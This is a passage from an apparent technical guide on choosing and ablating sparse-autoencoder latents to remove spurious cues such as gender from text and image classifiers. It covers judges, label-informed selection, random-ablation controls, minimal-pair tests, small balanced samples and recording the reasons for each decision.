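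Together, these figures imply that the greedy procedure achieved only about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning, so even a perfect judge selecting this way probably could not have recovered most of the gain that people missed. Their task was also easier than judging latents, because each concept came with a name and they didn't have to work out its meaning from passages.

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested human selection on 30-feature text classifiers, including some trained on biographies. For each question, ten Mechanical Turk workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated a feature. The researchers disabled the features that people rejected and refitted the last layer on the original data, much as SHIFT does. This improved classifiers trained on several kinds of flawed data.

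The first experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues includes a useful check on the judges. They asked people which class a feature suggested, then compared the answers with the classifier's weights. A feature scored badly if people linked it to positive reviews but the classifier used it as evidence for negative ones. A judge asked only about relevance would approve such a feature, since it concerns sentiment. They then sorted the features into three ranks by score and disabled each rank in turn. If the judgments are good, disabling the top rank should damage the classifier most and disabling the bottom rank should damage it least.

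A language model can also replace the expert in choosing which concepts to remove, and Enouen and Galhotra report strong results from doing this. But an improved classifier doesn't show that every choice was correct, for the same reason that the SHIFT accuracies didn't show that all 55 rejections were correct.

### Doing without the judge

Label-informed selection picks latents by how much they help to predict the cue, so it needs no judge. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report that people and a language model both found the latents selected this way interpretable and well matched to the cue. The researchers therefore dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases.

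Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used an even simpler rule for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They selected a latent if its mean activation on images with the cue exceeded its mean activation on images without it by at least a threshold τ. One task was to recognise gender in celebrity photographs without relying on blond hair. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images that placed photographed birds on land or water backgrounds.

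They chose τ on validation images in two ways. The cautious setting had to give good overall and worst-group accuracy. The other allowed a loss of up to 4% in the remaining groups to improve the worst one.

| Worst-group accuracy | No ablation | Cautious setting | Accepting a loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in photographs | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

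Selecting latents by labels replaces many judgments about relevance with one judgment about a threshold. Someone still had to decide how much accuracy loss was acceptable for the other groups.

These methods can't find a cue nobody has thought of. For example, labels for gender lead to gender latents, but not to a latent for the phrase "view full profile" that happens to mark the professors' websites. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small part of what a language model represents.

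A classifier trained to predict gender on the ambiguous set would also learn from nursing words, and the method would then select the latents the task needs. The labels therefore have to come from texts in which gender and profession vary separately. Joseph and colleagues also needed labels of this kind to choose τ, and Muhamed and colleagues needed them to choose how many latents to ablate.

The two approaches work well together. Once a judge has recognised gender as a cue, a short program can infer each person's gender from the pronouns in biographies of other occupations, such as teachers and lawyers, where both genders are common. Label-informed selection on those biographies can find gender latents that the judge kept by mistake or that fell below the shortlist's cutoff, but it can't replace the judge's search for other cues.

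### Ranking and ablating disputed latents

Before relying on a list, its makers should check the decisions that could be wrong. A latent is disputed if raters disagreed about it, if a language model's verdict changed between runs, if someone marked it mixed or unclear, or if label-informed selection contradicts the judge. To see how much the disputes matter, the makers can compare the results of ablating the latents on two versions of the list. The lenient version contains only the latents that everyone considers irrelevant, and the strict version adds all the disputed ones.

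The makers should first rank the disputed latents by their estimated effect on the classifier. Suppose there are ten, with effects of 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and seven of 0.02. The first two account for 85% of the 1.64 total, so most of the checking time should go to them. Ranking only disputed latents misses errors that everyone agrees on, so the makers should also check the five or so undisputed latents with the largest effects. The estimates also depend on the training data. A latent that fires only on male nurses will show no effect if the training data contains none, however much it matters later.

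Next, starting from the lenient list, they should ablate each disputed latent separately on a varied set of texts and count how many predictions change. If almost no predictions change, the dispute probably isn't worth settling. If many change, the decision matters, but the test doesn't show which decision is right.

Ablating latents one at a time can also miss those that matter together. If a text's total is 1.0 above the threshold and two latents contribute 0.6 each, ablating either one leaves the prediction unchanged, but ablating both reverses it. The list's makers should also ablate similar latents as a group, especially near-copies.

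Removing any part of a model can do damage, so a control is useful. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) switched off the parts of language models that seemed most important for a task and compared the damage with that from switching off a random set of the same size and mix of types. For most tasks, switching off the selected parts did more damage. But switching off parts selected for other tasks lowered accuracy nearly as much as switching off those selected for the task itself. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another.

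These parts were whole attention heads and processing blocks, which are much larger than latents. Single neurons were far more specific to their tasks. The same comparison still makes sense for a list of latents. If ablating 55 random latents from the shortlist helps the classifier as much as ablating the 55 the judge rejected, the improvement is no evidence that the judge chose well. For a fair comparison, the random latents should fire about as often as the rejected ones.

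### Testing the edited classifier on minimal pairs

Minimal-pair edits can also test the whole classifier if the tester records the change in the classifier's total instead of one latent's activation. The changes for the four invented latents would be as follows.

| List | Woman changed to man | Nurse changed to professor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | −9 | −4 |
| Correct list | 0 | −4 |
| One false removal ("nurse") | 0 | −2 |
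| One false retention ("she") | −4.5 | −4 |

The gender edit reveals the false retention, and the work edit reveals the false removal. A tester who made only gender edits would give a perfect score to a classifier that had lost half its evidence about work, or even to one that ignored its input completely.

This test is the best option when no real biographies of male nurses are available. Making both edits to fifty biographies produces 100 pairs, which one person can write in a day or a language model in minutes. The tester should report how often the prediction changes as well as the average change in the total, because large changes in opposite directions can average out to zero.

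Minimal pairs can detect only the cues that testers think to edit. A tester who changes only pronouns and first names will not discover that the classifier relies on website text. Testers can widen the search by editing the text that the disputed latents respond to, for instance by deleting "view full profile" from some biographies and adding it to others. If an edit changes the classifier's output by a surprisingly large amount, they should check whether the edit was clumsy before attributing the change to a latent.

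### Collecting a small balanced sample

Real texts can reveal problems that edited texts miss, because women's biographies may differ from men's in ways an editor would not think of. Even 25 biographies from each of the four groups are useful, though too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the classifier labels 80% of a group correctly, the 95% interval from 25 texts is roughly 64 to 96%.

The lowest of four noisy accuracy estimates also tends to be too low. If the true accuracy were 85% in every group, the lowest estimate would average about 78% in a sample of this size, and about 81% with 100 texts per group.

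Comparing two lists' predictions text by text is more sensitive than comparing their overall accuracies, because only the texts where their predictions differ matter. Suppose the strict and lenient lists give different predictions for 10 of the 100 biographies, and the strict list is right on 9 of them. If the lists were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

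As with a judge's prompt, anyone who uses the sample to settle disputes needs other texts for the final test. The simplest solution is to split the sample in half, though estimates from each half are less precise. The sample should also come from several sources. If all 100 biographies come from one university's website, they can't show whether the classifier relies on that site's house style. A sample balanced for gender may still be unbalanced for a cue that nobody has noticed.

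### Reporting both lists and recording the reasons

The makers should then publish each group's accuracy under both lists, before and after any retraining. If the worst group's accuracy is about the same under both, readers don't need to care how the disputes were settled. If it is much higher under the strict list, some of the disputed latents probably carry the cue. If it is much higher under the lenient list, some of them are probably relevant to the task. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the decisions were right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and both lists contain the same undisputed mistakes.

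Worst-group accuracy can mislead when reported alone. When Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier with the reduced dictionary, accuracy for the worst group rose from 48.6% to 57.1%, but the classifier relied on gender as much as before. Of female professors and male nurses, accuracy rose for one group and fell for the other. If the four groups were equally large, the average for these two fell slightly, from 62.3% to 61.2%. Figures for all four groups would have made this obvious.

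Finally, each latent needs a written record of its description, the evidence the judge saw, the decision and the reason for it, the estimated effect and the results of any tests. The record should also name the version of the criterion and the person or model that applied it. This lets others find errors later and shows which decisions to revisit when something changes. For example, if a company drops its policy against using gender, it needs to reconsider the latents it removed because of that policy, but not those it removed because they represented website text.

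Recording reasons also matters because people remove concepts for different purposes. Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may keep a "spurious" concept because it will work well in practice, or remove a legitimate one to see what the model uses instead. If no reason is recorded, a later user could easily mistake such a removal for a judgment that the latent was irrelevant.
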